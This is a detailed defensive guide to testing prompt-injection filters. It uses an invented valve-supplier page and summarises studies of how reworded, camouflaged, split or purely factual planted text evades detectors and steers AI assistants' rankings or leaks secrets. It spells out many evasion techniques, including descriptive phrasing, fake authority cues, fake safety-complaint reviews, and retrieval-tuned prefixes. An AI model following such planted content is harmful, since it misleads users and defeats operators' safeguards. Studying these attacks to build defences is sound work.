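On the valve page, the seller could replace the command with a statement that comparisons of this type of valve list Tarrow first. The assistant needs some order for the rows because the buyer has already asked for a comparison, so it could follow the statement as it would have followed the command. Rules that look for an imperative or for text addressed to automated systems would not match the statement.

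A reader would still notice that the sentence is about how to present suppliers and gives the buyer no information about valves. The false certificate claim, by contrast, contains no instruction and needs a different kind of check. The rewording may weaken the attack, since a model can attribute the statement to the directory without applying it to its own table.

*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) found that the most reliable way to get harmful content past a detector was to phrase it as description instead of commands. The paper studies skills, which are packages of instructions, documents and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. An AI system planted harmful content in these packages and could revise it after consulting the detector. The detector was itself a language model, so a detector meant to assess meaning can still depend heavily on grammar.

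The result comes from the AI system's revision logs rather than a controlled comparison of wordings. Agents are also expected to follow their skills, so a description in a skill probably has more influence than one on a web page. Rewording alone failed when the harmful act was recognisable under any description, such as sending a document's contents to an outside server. That limit offers little protection in the valve case, because comparisons normally rank one supplier above another.

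A statement can also work better than a command. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) planted 25 messages in imitation login pages and asked models whether each page was a phishing site. The most effective of their five main techniques was to claim that the page had a harmless purpose, such as training or research. With a basic prompt, this technique worked in 58.3% of trials on GPT-5 and 97.3% on Grok 4 Fast, compared with 39.9% and 65.1% across all messages. The claim bore directly on the question the models had to answer, so a statement about the order of suppliers may have less effect.

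### Authority without a name

Searle's classification also includes declarations, which change a state of affairs because the speaker has the institutional authority to do so, as when an official nominates someone to a post. A notice that makes Tarrow the preferred supplier is a declaration in form. It would be valid only if the standards body had issued it, and the impersonation cues on the valve page make it look as if the body had.

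The seller can remove names, job titles and notice layouts and still make the decision seem settled. The page might refer to applicable requirements without identifying who set them, or treat Tarrow's preferred status as something every buyer already knows. Rules that look for the removed cues then have nothing to match. A reader would want to know who set the requirements and would not be able to find out from the page.

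How much force the instruction loses depends on whether the model was responding to the name or to the general air of authority. In the competition, attempts that argued for the requested action did as well as attempts that claimed an identity, although many probably did both. An official style clearly helped some attackers. One participant wrote 11 nearly identical attacks in the style of formal documents announcing a new operating framework, and these succeeded in eight scenarios across five models.

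Koide and colleagues found that the brand whose login page they copied made little difference to whether their attacks succeeded. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.10 to 0.15 between brand and success. Copying a brand's login page is different from citing a name in support of an order, but the result suggests that a rule for particular brands would detect little of what makes such an attack work.

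### Blending into the document and the task

Domain camouflage gives the planted sentence the vocabulary and tone of the text around it. On the valve page, the seller could place it among genuine selection criteria and use the terms of a tender, such as weighting and lead time. The sentence could even remain an imperative, because buying guides contain many of them. The developer's patterns for "rank" and "approve" would then match words that belong on the page. Heimann and colleagues disguised orders this way by rewriting them as contract clauses. Measuring how far camouflage lowers detection in general requires controlled tests.

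A careful reader might notice that every criterion except the one naming Tarrow applies to any supplier. The disguise may also weaken the attack, because the more the sentence resembles ordinary advice to buyers, the easier it is for the model to treat it as information and weigh it against other pages.

An attacker can disguise the purpose of an act by presenting it as a routine step, whatever words the text uses. EchoLeak, an attack that could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, used an email written as if to its human recipient. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the email phrased its instructions as routine steps, and addressing a person helped it get past a classifier. A rule that looks for text addressed to AI systems would not have flagged this email.

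That rule may rarely match anything on promotional pages. Among 1,040 planted instructions that promoted a product or other content, Khodayari and colleagues labelled only two as explicitly addressing AI systems and 279 as using urgency or claiming authority. The developer's score gives 2 points for an address to automated systems and 1 for each impersonation cue, and those weights may need to be reversed for this kind of page.

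Disguising an injection as a routine step limits what the attacker can ask for. Ranking suppliers is part of any comparison, but emailing the buyer's contracts to a stranger is not, and a reader would notice the mismatch. The competition can't show how much this limit matters, because its organisers chose harmful acts related to the agent's task in every scenario. On the valve page, the buyer's best clue is that the step benefits Tarrow and not the buyer.

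### Splitting the content across passages

The attacker can also split the instruction across passages so that no part looks suspicious alone. One passage might define a grade of supplier that only Tarrow meets, and another might state that comparisons begin with that grade. A filter that scores passages separately would treat these as a definition and a remark about layout.

Splitting can happen without any effort by the attacker. The original valve page scores 6 as a whole, but retrieval systems often cut pages into passages. If the heading and notice layout end up in one passage and the ranking sentence in another, the passages score 2 and 4, both below the threshold of 5.

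Scoring all the retrieved text together would reunite the parts, but it would also add up harmless cues. Ten ordinary valve pages are likely to include at least one organisation's name, one job title, one formal notice and one urgent phrase, which together score 4 points. One legitimate line addressed to automated systems would then raise the total to 6, and the filter would flag the whole set.

Splitting an injection across passages makes it less likely to work, because the search has to return every part and the model has to connect them. If the search returned each of two passages 60% of the time, independently of the other, it would return both only 36% of the time. Passages from the same page on the same subject tend to be returned together, so the actual drop would usually be smaller. A reader who saw both passages would notice that the grade appears nowhere else and that only one company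 qualifies.

### Three more versions of the valve page

The developer can now write three test pages that all aim to put Tarrow first.

The descriptive version keeps the heading, the standards body's name and the numbered clauses. Its ranking sentence now describes how comparisons of these valves list the suppliers.

The checklist version has no heading or clauses. It reads like a buying guide, mentions the standards body only in the technical data, and makes Tarrow's position the last step of an ordinary comparison. It combines domain camouflage with the routine step.

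The split version puts the invented grade in a passage about certification and the rule for using it in a passage about comparison tables.

| Version | Organisation's name | Notice format | Address to automated systems | Order about output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As posted | fires | fires | fires | fires | 6 |
| Descriptive | fires | fires | no | no | 2 |
| Checklist | fires | no | no | no | 1 |
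| Split, certification passage | fires | no | no | no | 1 |
| Split, comparison passage | no | no | no | no | 0 |

The checklist version contains an instruction about the table, but the rule for orders about output doesn't match it because the rule requires a term for an automated reader near the verb. If the developer removed that requirement, the page would score 3, and so would many legitimate buying guides. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch the checklist version, but it would also flag every harmless page that names a standards body, which was 80% of harmless pages in the earlier invented figures.

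A buyer who compared any of the three versions with the suppliers' own pages could see that Tarrow's price, delivery and certification don't justify ranking it first. The developer should run each version through the assistant with the filter off before writing new rules, because a version that doesn't change the table needs no rule.

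## Testing a filter with reworded instructions

The three new versions of the valve page show which rules a rewording can avoid. The developer also needs to know how often rewordings get past the filter, and how often they then change the comparison. A test can measure both if it varies the wording and keeps everything else the same. For the purchasing assistant, it could work like this:

1. Write each planted request twice, as a stock command and as a rewording. Give both versions the same aim and put them in the same place on the same page.
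2. Add harmless controls. Some should be the same pages with nothing planted, and others should be genuine notices and buying guides in similar language.
3. Ask people who haven't seen the rules to write the rewordings, with at least five wordings of each type.
4. Fix the rules and the threshold. Then run every page through the filter, and through the assistant with the filter switched off.
5. Show the rules to a tester, who rewrites the pages to get past them while keeping their effect on the table.

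The people who wrote the rules are poor choices for step 3, because they will mostly think of rewordings they have already covered. The developer should also keep the results for each wording separate, since an average can hide one wording that works every time.

### Matched pairs

Pairing each stock command with a rewording that makes the same request rules out the request as the cause of a difference in detection. If the stock commands asked for a ranking and the rewordings asked for an email, the difference could come from the request instead of the wording. *Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) uses pairs to test domain camouflage. The study has 45 tasks, 15 each in finance, law and general question answering. Each task has a clean document of 200 to 400 words and a wrong output that the attacker wants.

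Pai took the stock attacks from 20 templates, including override commands and claims of authority. For the camouflaged attacks, a language model read the document and wrote the same request in its vocabulary and tone, three times per task. The detector was also a language model. Its prompt contained three stock attacks and two clean documents as examples, and it returned a verdict with a level of confidence. Pai's measure is the camouflage detection gap:

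**gap = detection rate for stock attacks − detection rate for camouflaged attacks**

| Detector's model | Stock attacks detected | Camouflaged attacks detected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 9.7% | 84.0 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55.6% | 44.4 points |

The detector never caught the camouflaged version in a pair while missing the stock one. The gap was widest for legal documents on both models, and Pai attributes this to the documents' formulaic clauses. The numbered clauses on the valve page might also help hide an injection.

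The detector was highly confident in its clean verdict for 118 of the 122 attacks it missed on Llama and 58 of the 60 it missed on Gemini. A developer therefore can't catch most of these misses by sending uncertain cases to a reviewer.

Some of the paper's counts conflict. It reports 122 misses on Llama, but its 118 high-confidence and 12 low-confidence misses add up to 130. The 122 misses and 14 detections add up to 136, although there were only 135 trials. The detection rate for camouflaged attacks on Llama appears as 9.7%, 10.4% and 11.1%. These errors are small compared with the 84-point gap, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures. There is also less evidence than the number of trials suggests, because the three camouflaged texts written for each document have much in common. It is safer to treat the study as 45 comparisons per model.

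Pai then added three camouflaged examples to the detector's prompt, one for each domain. Detection of camouflaged attacks rose from 54.8% to 90.4% on Gemini, but only from 11.1% to 19.4% on Llama. Pai reports no false-alarm rate for harmless documents, so it is unclear whether the Gemini detector became better at recognising camouflage or just flagged more documents of every kind.

Pai also tried Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content such as violence. It flagged 11.1% of the stock attacks and none of the camouflaged ones. Pai had not saved the original camouflaged texts, so this test used substitutes.

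All of these detectors were language models or trained classifiers. A phrase list would probably have done even worse, because Pai told the attacking model to avoid stock phrases. Both main models are old by the standards of 2026, and Llama 3.1 8B is small.

### From detection to effective success

Pai also measured how often the model followed each kind of text. Multiplying the share of texts that pass the detector by the share that the model follows gives an estimate of the attack's effective success rate.

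| Model and wording | Passes the detector | Model follows it | Estimated effective success | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stock | 6.2% | 18.9% | 1.2% | 0–6.2% |
| Llama, camouflaged | 90.3% | 11.8% | 10.7% | 2.1–11.8% |
| Gemini, stock | 0% | 55.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini, camouflaged | 44.4% | 65.9% | 29.3% | 10.3–44.4% |

Camouflage made the attack weaker on Llama, but effective success still rose about ninefold because many more texts got past the detector. On Gemini, camouflage helped texts get past the detector and also made the attack stronger.

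The estimates assume that the texts that pass the filter are no more or less persuasive than the rest. The last column shows the possible range without this assumption. The upper limit is the smaller of the two rates, and the lower limit is the amount by which their sum exceeds 100%. For Gemini, camouflage does better even without the assumption. For Llama, the ranges overlap, so the ninefold increase depends on the assumption.

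The 11.8% figure is uncertain. Pai reports that camouflaged attacks succeeded 9.9 times as often when three Llama agents debated their answers. Starting from 11.8%, that would give an impossible 117%, so the debate experiment must have had a lower starting rate.

A better test records both outcomes for the same text. Zhu (2026) did this in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, using planted text that imitates metadata. Retrieval systems often attach labels to documents, such as where a document came from or whether the model may quote it. Zhu wrote such labels into the documents without including any commands. The system prompt instructed the model not to reveal a fake credential in the document, and the user asked for the exact line containing it. The attack succeeded if the model copied all or part of the credential.

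Zhu compared these forged labels with ordinary commands on DeepSeek V4 Pro and passed both through two detectors. The table shows the estimate from multiplication next to the effective success Zhu observed.

| Detector and wording | Passes | Model leaks | Estimated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, forged labels | 98.0% | 20.5% | 20.1% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek, commands | 27.1% | 30.0% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
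| Gemini, forged labels | 31.8% | 20.5% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemini, commands | 0% | 30.0% | 0% | 0% |

The estimates were off by about one percentage point at most, so the ones for Pai's study are plausible, though they could be less accurate because Pai's texts varied more than Zhu's small set of templates. The commands were the stronger attack before filtering but much the weaker one after filtering with the DeepSeek detector, so a developer who looked only at attack success before filtering would have worried about the wrong wording.

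### Controls

Zhu's commands contained an average of 3.25 command cues and no metadata cues, while the forged labels contained an average of 5.67 metadata cues and no command cues. A phrase list built for commands would miss the forged labels, though a rule for impersonation cues might catch them.

Zhu also tested a mild permission to quote, which contained no command or forged label. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it raised the leak rate by 17.5 points, compared with 20.5 for forged labels and 30.0 for commands. On the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, it raised the rate by 36 points, more than either forged labels or commands did. A surface filter that caught every command and forged label would still let this effective attack through.

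Each of these increases is measured against the same prompt without the planted text. Qwen3.5-397B leaked the credential in 91.5% of trials with a forged label that allowed disclosure, but also in 68.0% of trials with no label, so the label accounts for 23.5 percentage points. GLM-4.7 leaked so often without an attack that the test could hardly show any effect.

The valve test needs the same control, because Tarrow might deserve first place in some comparisons. Suppose Tarrow comes first in 30 of 100 runs with nothing planted and in 45 of 100 with the planted sentence. The sentence has changed about 15 results in every 100, so reporting only the raw rate of 45 would overstate its effect.

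Other controls can show which part of a text causes the effect. On Qwen, the leak rate was 69.0% with a nonsense label and 67.0% with a label forbidding quotation, both close to the rate without a label. The model was responding to what the label meant. In a separate test on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a claim of authority written into the document raised the leak rate from 0% to 25.0%, but the rate stayed at 0% when the document only quoted the claim.

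Whether the filter should look for impersonation cues depends partly on the model that the assistant uses, so the developer has to run the controls on that model. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, official-sounding text made the attack work better, so forcing attackers to drop it would help somewhat. In the same test, the document's claim of authority had no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro Low, though in another of Zhu's tests, labeling the text as an official note worked 14.0% of the time. GPT-5.5 leaked in 1.2% of trials with forged labels and 0.1% of trials with commands.

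Zhu found that telling DeepSeek V4 Pro in the prompt that labels inside documents are only data reduced leaks caused by forged labels from 19.0% to 0.2%. A general warning was less reliable. On Qwen, the leak rate rose from 85.4% to 93.5% after Zhu added one.

### Several wordings of each type

Two sentences with the same kind of rewording can have completely different effects. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested an agent that held a fake secret token and was told not to send it anywhere except one trusted server. The agent read a web page and then chose one action. Its tools only recorded the action it attempted, so nothing left the machine. An attack counted as a success if the agent kept the secret after reading a clean page and leaked it after reading the planted one.

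The researchers began with ten kinds of openly worded attack, including direct commands, hidden HTML and encoded text. GPT-4o followed none of them in 200 trials. They then reworded one attack in seven ways. Some versions presented the token as something the request needed in order to be valid, and others made the attacker's server look like the trusted one. Two rewordings worked in every trial, three worked in 70%, 40% and 10% of trials respectively, and two never worked. Including the original wording, which also never worked, the eight versions succeeded in 40% of trials overall.

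Other models differed in which wordings they followed. One page that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on GPT-4o-mini. Across the eight pages, attack success reached 86.2% on Gemma 2 9B, up from 22.0% for the openly worded attacks. Rewording made almost no difference on Mistral 7B, which had followed 26.0% of the openly worded attacks.

Rahman and Kim then wrote five paraphrases of each of the two strongest rewordings and ran ten trials per paraphrase. When the token was disguised as a checksum, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. When it was disguised as a configuration value, the mean was 14% and the highest rate was 70%, so the other four paraphrases must have failed every time. A developer who tested only one paraphrase of either rewording could have concluded that the model was safe or that it was defenceless.

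### Why the best of several wordings matters

An attacker can try several wordings, perhaps on a private copy of a similar assistant, and post the best one. The useful figure is therefore the chance that at least one of k different wordings works, rather than the average success rate. Rahman and Kim calculated this chance for the checksum paraphrases, and their results fit success rates of 0%, 0%, 60%, 100% and 100% for the five texts. From those rates, one can also calculate what an attacker would gain by repeating one randomly chosen paraphrase.

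| Attempts | Different wordings | Same wording repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 82% | 57% |
| 3 | 96% | 59% |
| 4 | 100% | 59% |

Repeating a wording soon stops helping the attacker, because two of the five wordings never work. Changing the wording gives the attacker a new chance of finding one that works. For the same reason, a developer with time for 50 trials learns more by trying ten wordings five times each than by trying one wording 50 times.

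The 96% applies to the checksum disguise, which the researchers chose for this test because it had already worked well. For the configuration disguise, only one paraphrase was effective. Three random paraphrases would include it 60% of the time, and it would then work 70% of the time, so the attack would succeed 42% of the time.

Suppose a developer tests ten wordings against each of two filters, and effective success averages 10% for both. Against the first filter, each wording has a 10% chance of success. Against the second, nine wordings always fail and one always succeeds. A seller who tries all ten wordings once has a 65% chance of at least one success against the first filter. Against the second, the seller is certain to succeed and can then keep using the page that worked. Because the mean doesn't show this difference, the test report should also include the highest success rate for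 any one wording and show how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of wordings tried.

The highest success rate may be partly luck, so the developer should run the best wording again on fresh trials and report the second result. If ten wordings each had a true success rate of 10% and the developer ran ten trials of each, at least one wording would score 30% or more about half the time.

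### How easily an attacker finds a new wording

Paraphrases succeeded, but not every new disguise works. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 pages with new reasons to include the token, such as presenting it as a tracking number. All 13 failed in all ten trials, though the researchers had expected some to succeed. In the 60 trials they examined more closely, the agent never tried to send anything out.

Ideas that had failed on new pages sometimes worked when the researchers put them into the page that had already succeeded. Changing only the name and purpose of the disguised field gave success rates of up to 60%. Fields that sounded like passwords or keys failed in both kinds of page. An attacker therefore gains most by copying a whole page that works. Once such a page becomes public, the developer should add the original to the phrase list and several paraphrases of it to the test.

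Rahman and Kim give an upper limit of 2.9% for the success rate on the new pages, based on no successes in 130 trials. That limit applies to further trials of similar pages. For the share of new disguises that would work, the sample is only 13, so the usual 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 23%. An automated search could also try far more than 13 disguises.

Rahman and Kim also removed the agent's orders to keep the token secret. The open attacks still failed, and the success rate of the reworded ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, so the orders had done little to protect the token. The researchers conclude that the model followed the reworded instructions because it took them for part of the task, not because the rewording overcame a refusal.

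That 6-point increase is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same test. With the orders in place, GPT-4o leaked the token 51 times in 160 trials on one run and 64 times on another. The leak rates differ by 8 points. Rahman and Kim call this a swing of about 13 points, but 13 is the difference in the number of leaks. One run is not enough to compare two filters whose results are close.

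### A tester who knows the filter

None of the rewordings so far was written to beat a particular filter. Pai's attacking model avoided certain phrases but got no feedback from the detector, so an attacker could push the detection rate below 9.7%.

Chang and colleagues show how much a test result can change when the attack is revised in response to it. They tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds a text. The filter looked promising at first because their planted texts had higher perplexity than clean documents. The researchers then repeated the planted text within the document, which lowered its perplexity below that of the clean documents, and the attack still worked. Another defence rephrased the user's question before searching, and they got around it by preparing the planted text for several phrasings at once.

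Rahman and Kim saw the same result with their own check on outgoing text, which stopped every encoding they had planned for but always missed a new one.

For the valve test, the tester should receive the full list of rules and weights and see the score after each attempt. A reworded version counts as a success only if it passes the filter and still moves Tarrow up the table. Without the second condition, the tester could get any page through by deleting the planted sentence. The developer should set the number of attempts in advance and record how many the tester needed, because a filter beaten on the second attempt is weaker than one beaten on the fiftieth. The developer has to test any rule written in response on new wordings, since it will catch the ones that prompted it.

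A test set also becomes less useful as models improve. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the tests no longer separated good results from better ones. OpenAI responded by training a model to search for new attacks. A developer with a small budget can do something similar by asking a language model for more paraphrases of the pages that came closest to working.

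### Testing the whole system

A planted text can pass every lab test and still fail because the search never returns it. This happened to the instructions without a prefix in the study by Chang and colleagues, so they added a short one only to make the text's vector resemble that of an expected question. They found the prefix by sampling thousands of candidates, keeping those that scored best and sampling again from similar ones. With OpenAI's embedding model, this cost about $0.21 per question. On one financial collection, the text with its prefix reached the top five results for at least 90% of questions with each of eight embedding models.

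The prefix worked less well when the collection already held many close matches for the question. It also often failed with embedding models other than the one used to prepare it. The study covers only vector search, without the reranking step that many systems add.

The unprepared texts had little to do with the questions, which helps explain why the search never returned them. But most of the valve page is real information about valves, so it may need no preparation. The developer can find out by adding it to the index and asking ordinary questions.

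Skipping the search can also give the wrong attack success rate. Chang and colleagues tested an email assistant based on GPT-4o-mini. An instruction to run code worked in 4% of trials when they placed it directly in the model's input, and in 26% when the assistant retrieved it with its prefix.

How a system splits documents into passages also matters. In Zhu's tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, forged labels raised the leak rate from 0% to as much as 47.0% with one retrieval method, but only to 3.0% with another that split documents into paragraphs. Zhu suspects that the split separated the label from the credential. Results can also change when no one has deliberately changed the system. Zhu reports a leak rate of 0% for one label on Gemini 3.1 Pro Low in one experiment and 29.0% in a later one that appears to use the same retrieval set-up, and does not explain the difference.

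The program that runs a model can affect whether an injection succeeds as much as the model itself does. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on command-line tasks, and planted instructions succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. The researchers then repeated 456 successful attacks on the same models in two commercial coding programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 102 worked again. Some of that drop is probably chance, because an attack that succeeds once may fail on a second try even in the same program.

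Rahman and Kim saw a similar difference when they tried their pages on the ChatGPT website. Pages that worked up to 100% of the time on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API failed there in all 48 valid trials. The website may use a different model, a different system prompt or its own filter, and the researchers could not tell which. They also checked only whether the token appeared in the reply and gave the assistant no way to send it elsewhere.

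Scoring can also introduce errors. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each attack had succeeded and compared its decisions with those of human reviewers. Agreement was 0.53 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the judge tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models reached 0.92. The valve test can avoid this problem because a short program can read the order of the suppliers in the table.

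### Results for current models

Most of the detailed studies use models that developers have since replaced. For newer models, the main source is the system card, a document in which a developer reports its safety tests at release. The attack success rates below don't reflect any surface filter that a customer might add.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
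| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 | not given | 16.5% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 | not given | 20.0% in 15 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the last four rows from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. Gray Swan is a security company that runs attack tests for several developers.

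More attempts helped the attacker on every model with both figures, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 4.7% chance per attempt on Opus 4.5, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the reported figure was 63%. Some targets probably resisted nearly every attack while others failed after a few attempts. A developer therefore can't estimate the risk from a persistent seller by extrapolating from a single-attempt rate.

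The setting can matter more than the model version. Opus 4.8 followed injected instructions in 0.5% of single attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In a browser test without safeguards, the rate was 31.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, and Anthropic's safeguards lowered it to 0.5%. For Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%.

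Developers also test different things. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own robustness score for the newer GPT-6 Sol, which implies that about 2.9% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's test succeeded. That figure can't be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5, which comes from a different test that allows 15 attempts.

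Gray Swan has since published results that don't depend on the developers' own reports. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts the rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%.

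If the purchasing assistant ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a filter could stop few additional attacks of the kind in Gray Swan's test, because the model already resists most of them. If it ran on Nemotron, a filter could stop far more, but a seller would also have many more effective wordings to try against the filter. These headline rates don't measure how often a model would follow a mild suggestion about how to rank three suppliers, which is a much smaller request than handing over data.

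## Checking for false claims that contain no instruction

Every reworded valve page still contained a request about the comparison table, even if it was well hidden. The seller can also leave out the request and rely on a false statement, such as the earlier claim that only Tarrow holds a required certificate. A detector that looks for instructions would find none on that page, and the developer's rules gave the page only 2 points.

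### False answers planted in a database

In *PoisonedRAG*, an early study of this kind of attack, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) picked factual questions and a wrong answer for each, then wrote passages with two parts. One was a short text by GPT-4 that would lead a model to the wrong answer. The other made the search return the passage, and in the simpler version of the attack it was just the question.

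The researchers added five passages per question, containing false claims but no instructions, to a database of about 2.7 million texts. The model then gave the wrong answer to 97% of the questions, compared with 62% when the planted texts instructed it to give that answer. Part of the gap comes from the search, since the false passages made up 96% of the top five results and the instructions only 73%. On a second collection, where the search returned both kinds almost every time, the false passages succeeded for 99% of questions and the instructions for 93%.

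These conditions favoured the attacker because nearly everything the model read was planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when the false passages outnumber those with the correct answer. A seller with one of ten retrieved pages is therefore in a weaker position.

### Claims and commands in the same place

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested what a single page can do to a ranking. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and tours, and saved the web pages behind the answers. They then edited one page and gave the model the same pages again in the same order. A second model wrote the edits and had up to 20 attempts to bring a chosen business to first place. The researchers measured the result as normalised rank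 gain:

**rank gain = (starting rank − best rank reached) ÷ (length of the list − 1), limited to between −1 and 1**

A business that climbs from fourth to second in a list of five gains 0.5. A business missing from the list counts as one place below the last.

In the visible text of the page, claims had a mean gain of 0.958 and commands 0.208, with 12 trials of each. The limit makes these scores slightly generous, because an unlisted business that reaches only second place also scores 1. But claims took first place in 10 of their 12 trials, and commands in only 2 of theirs. The gap was wider on the newer model, Sonnet 5 (0.917 against 0.042), which sometimes identified commands as embedded instructions and named the page they came from.

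The sample is small. Each set of 12 trials covers three techniques, two queries and two models, so the whole comparison uses only two queries. Each score is the best of up to 20 attempts, so the scores measure what a persistent seller could find. Chance movement is unlikely to explain the results, because none of the chosen businesses reached first place in 160 runs with unedited pages. When the researchers replayed all the winning edits from the study in fresh sessions, the business kept first place 80.5% of the time.

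One run, with claims hidden in link titles, suggests that specific figures work better than general praise. General praise earned a tour operator only an honourable mention. The operator rose to second place after the attacking model imitated the specific review figures that the answer had cited for rivals. Repeating the claim across many links pushed the operator off the list again, and going back to fewer copies moved it to first. The answer attributed the false figures to the operator when it ranked second but stated them as fact when it ranked first, so a user could no longer tell that they came from the seller.

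### Safety complaints written as reviews

A seller can also promote Tarrow by discrediting Norvane and Pellick. Zendel, Levy and colleagues tested this in *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) with fake reviews for ten travel services, such as taxi drivers and surf schools. They ran 50 queries per service asking models to choose a provider, and a quarter of the reviews on each page were fake. The main type of fake review accused the real providers of causing or hiding a safety hazard, then recommended an invented company.

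None of the reviews is addressed to the model. The published examples do include commands for readers to choose the company, but honest reviewers write the same way.

| Planted text | Success with no filter | Behind ProtectAI's classifier | Behind Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety complaint | 60.4% | 60.4% | 47.1% |
| Instruction to the model | 66.0% | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| Complaint of ethical misconduct | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

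Without a filter, the complaints were slightly less effective than the instructions. With either detector in place, they were much more effective than the instructions, because ProtectAI's classifier let all of them through and Lakera Guard let through 78%. Lakera Guard also flagged 8% of genuine reviews, so some of the complaints it caught may have been ordinary false alarms.

The filtered figures are estimates that multiply the success rate by the share of texts that pass the filter. This assumes that a filter removes either all the planted reviews on a page or none. In practice it would remove some, and the rest might be enough for the attack to succeed. On a page with 120 reviews, four fake ones succeeded in 74% of trials and 32 succeeded in 78%. The true success rates with filtering could therefore be higher for both complaints and instructions, and the gap between them could be smaller.

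The study covers six models but tests the instructions and the misconduct complaints on only four. The 60.4% figure probably comes from those four as well, since the published rates for all six average 66.0%.

The controls show that the content of the accusation matters. The same number of misconduct complaints, planted in the same place, did about as well as reviews that only praised the invented company (6.8%). With nothing planted, the models chose that company for 0.7% of queries. When safety complaints worked, the model had usually ruled out a real provider on safety grounds instead of ranking it lower (97–99% of successes on four models and 70–75% on the other two).

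Two other types of fake review did about as well on most models. One claims an endorsement from an official body, and the other compares providers on specific qualities, such as a guide's expertise.

| Model | Safety complaint | Specific comparison | Official endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
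| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

The comparisons worked far better than general praise on most models, which fits the tour operator's climb in the test by Caville and colleagues. Two of the models have identical rates in two columns, which may be a copying error.

The false certificate claim on the valve page resembles an official endorsement and also gives the model a reason to rule out Norvane and Pellick. It could influence the model in both ways, although nobody has tested it on industrial products.

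Zendel and colleagues also served a page with fake reviews to four browser agents, with 20 trials of each attack. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the invented company every time after reading safety complaints and 20% of the time after reading instructions. The rates were 60% and 0% for Perplexity's Comet, and 20% and 0% for OpenAI's Codex browser. Brave's assistant chose the invented company every time with both attacks.

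How often the fake reviews reached a model depended on the search. The researchers tested two services, each with nine or ten review pages, including two with fake complaints. With keyword search, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the invented company in 30–57% of queries. With vector search, it did so in 1% of queries when the system fetched one or three pages and 31% when it fetched five. Five pages chosen at random from so small a collection would include a planted page about 80% of the time, but the vector search included one only 70% of the time. It seems to have ranked the planted pages low, though a seller could tune a page for the search, as Chang and colleagues did.

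### A brand that doesn't exist

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, made an even smaller change. They collected real search results, mostly in Chinese, for 225 products and replaced the main brand on some pages with an invented one, leaving the rest of the text the same. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer named the invented brand.

Changing the brand on the top three pages fooled 12 models at rates ranging from 13.3% to 73.8%. A single changed page fooled the six openly available models 2–27% of the time when it was the top result and 1–4% of the time when it was lower down. Attackers can often reach the top position, because over half of the first-ranked results came from sites where any account holder can post.

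Models were most resistant in markets they already had information about. The average rate was lowest for phones and computers, at 22.8%, and highest for restaurants, at 81.7%. The rate for pressure valves is probably closer to the rate for restaurants, since few models will have reliable information about small valve makers.

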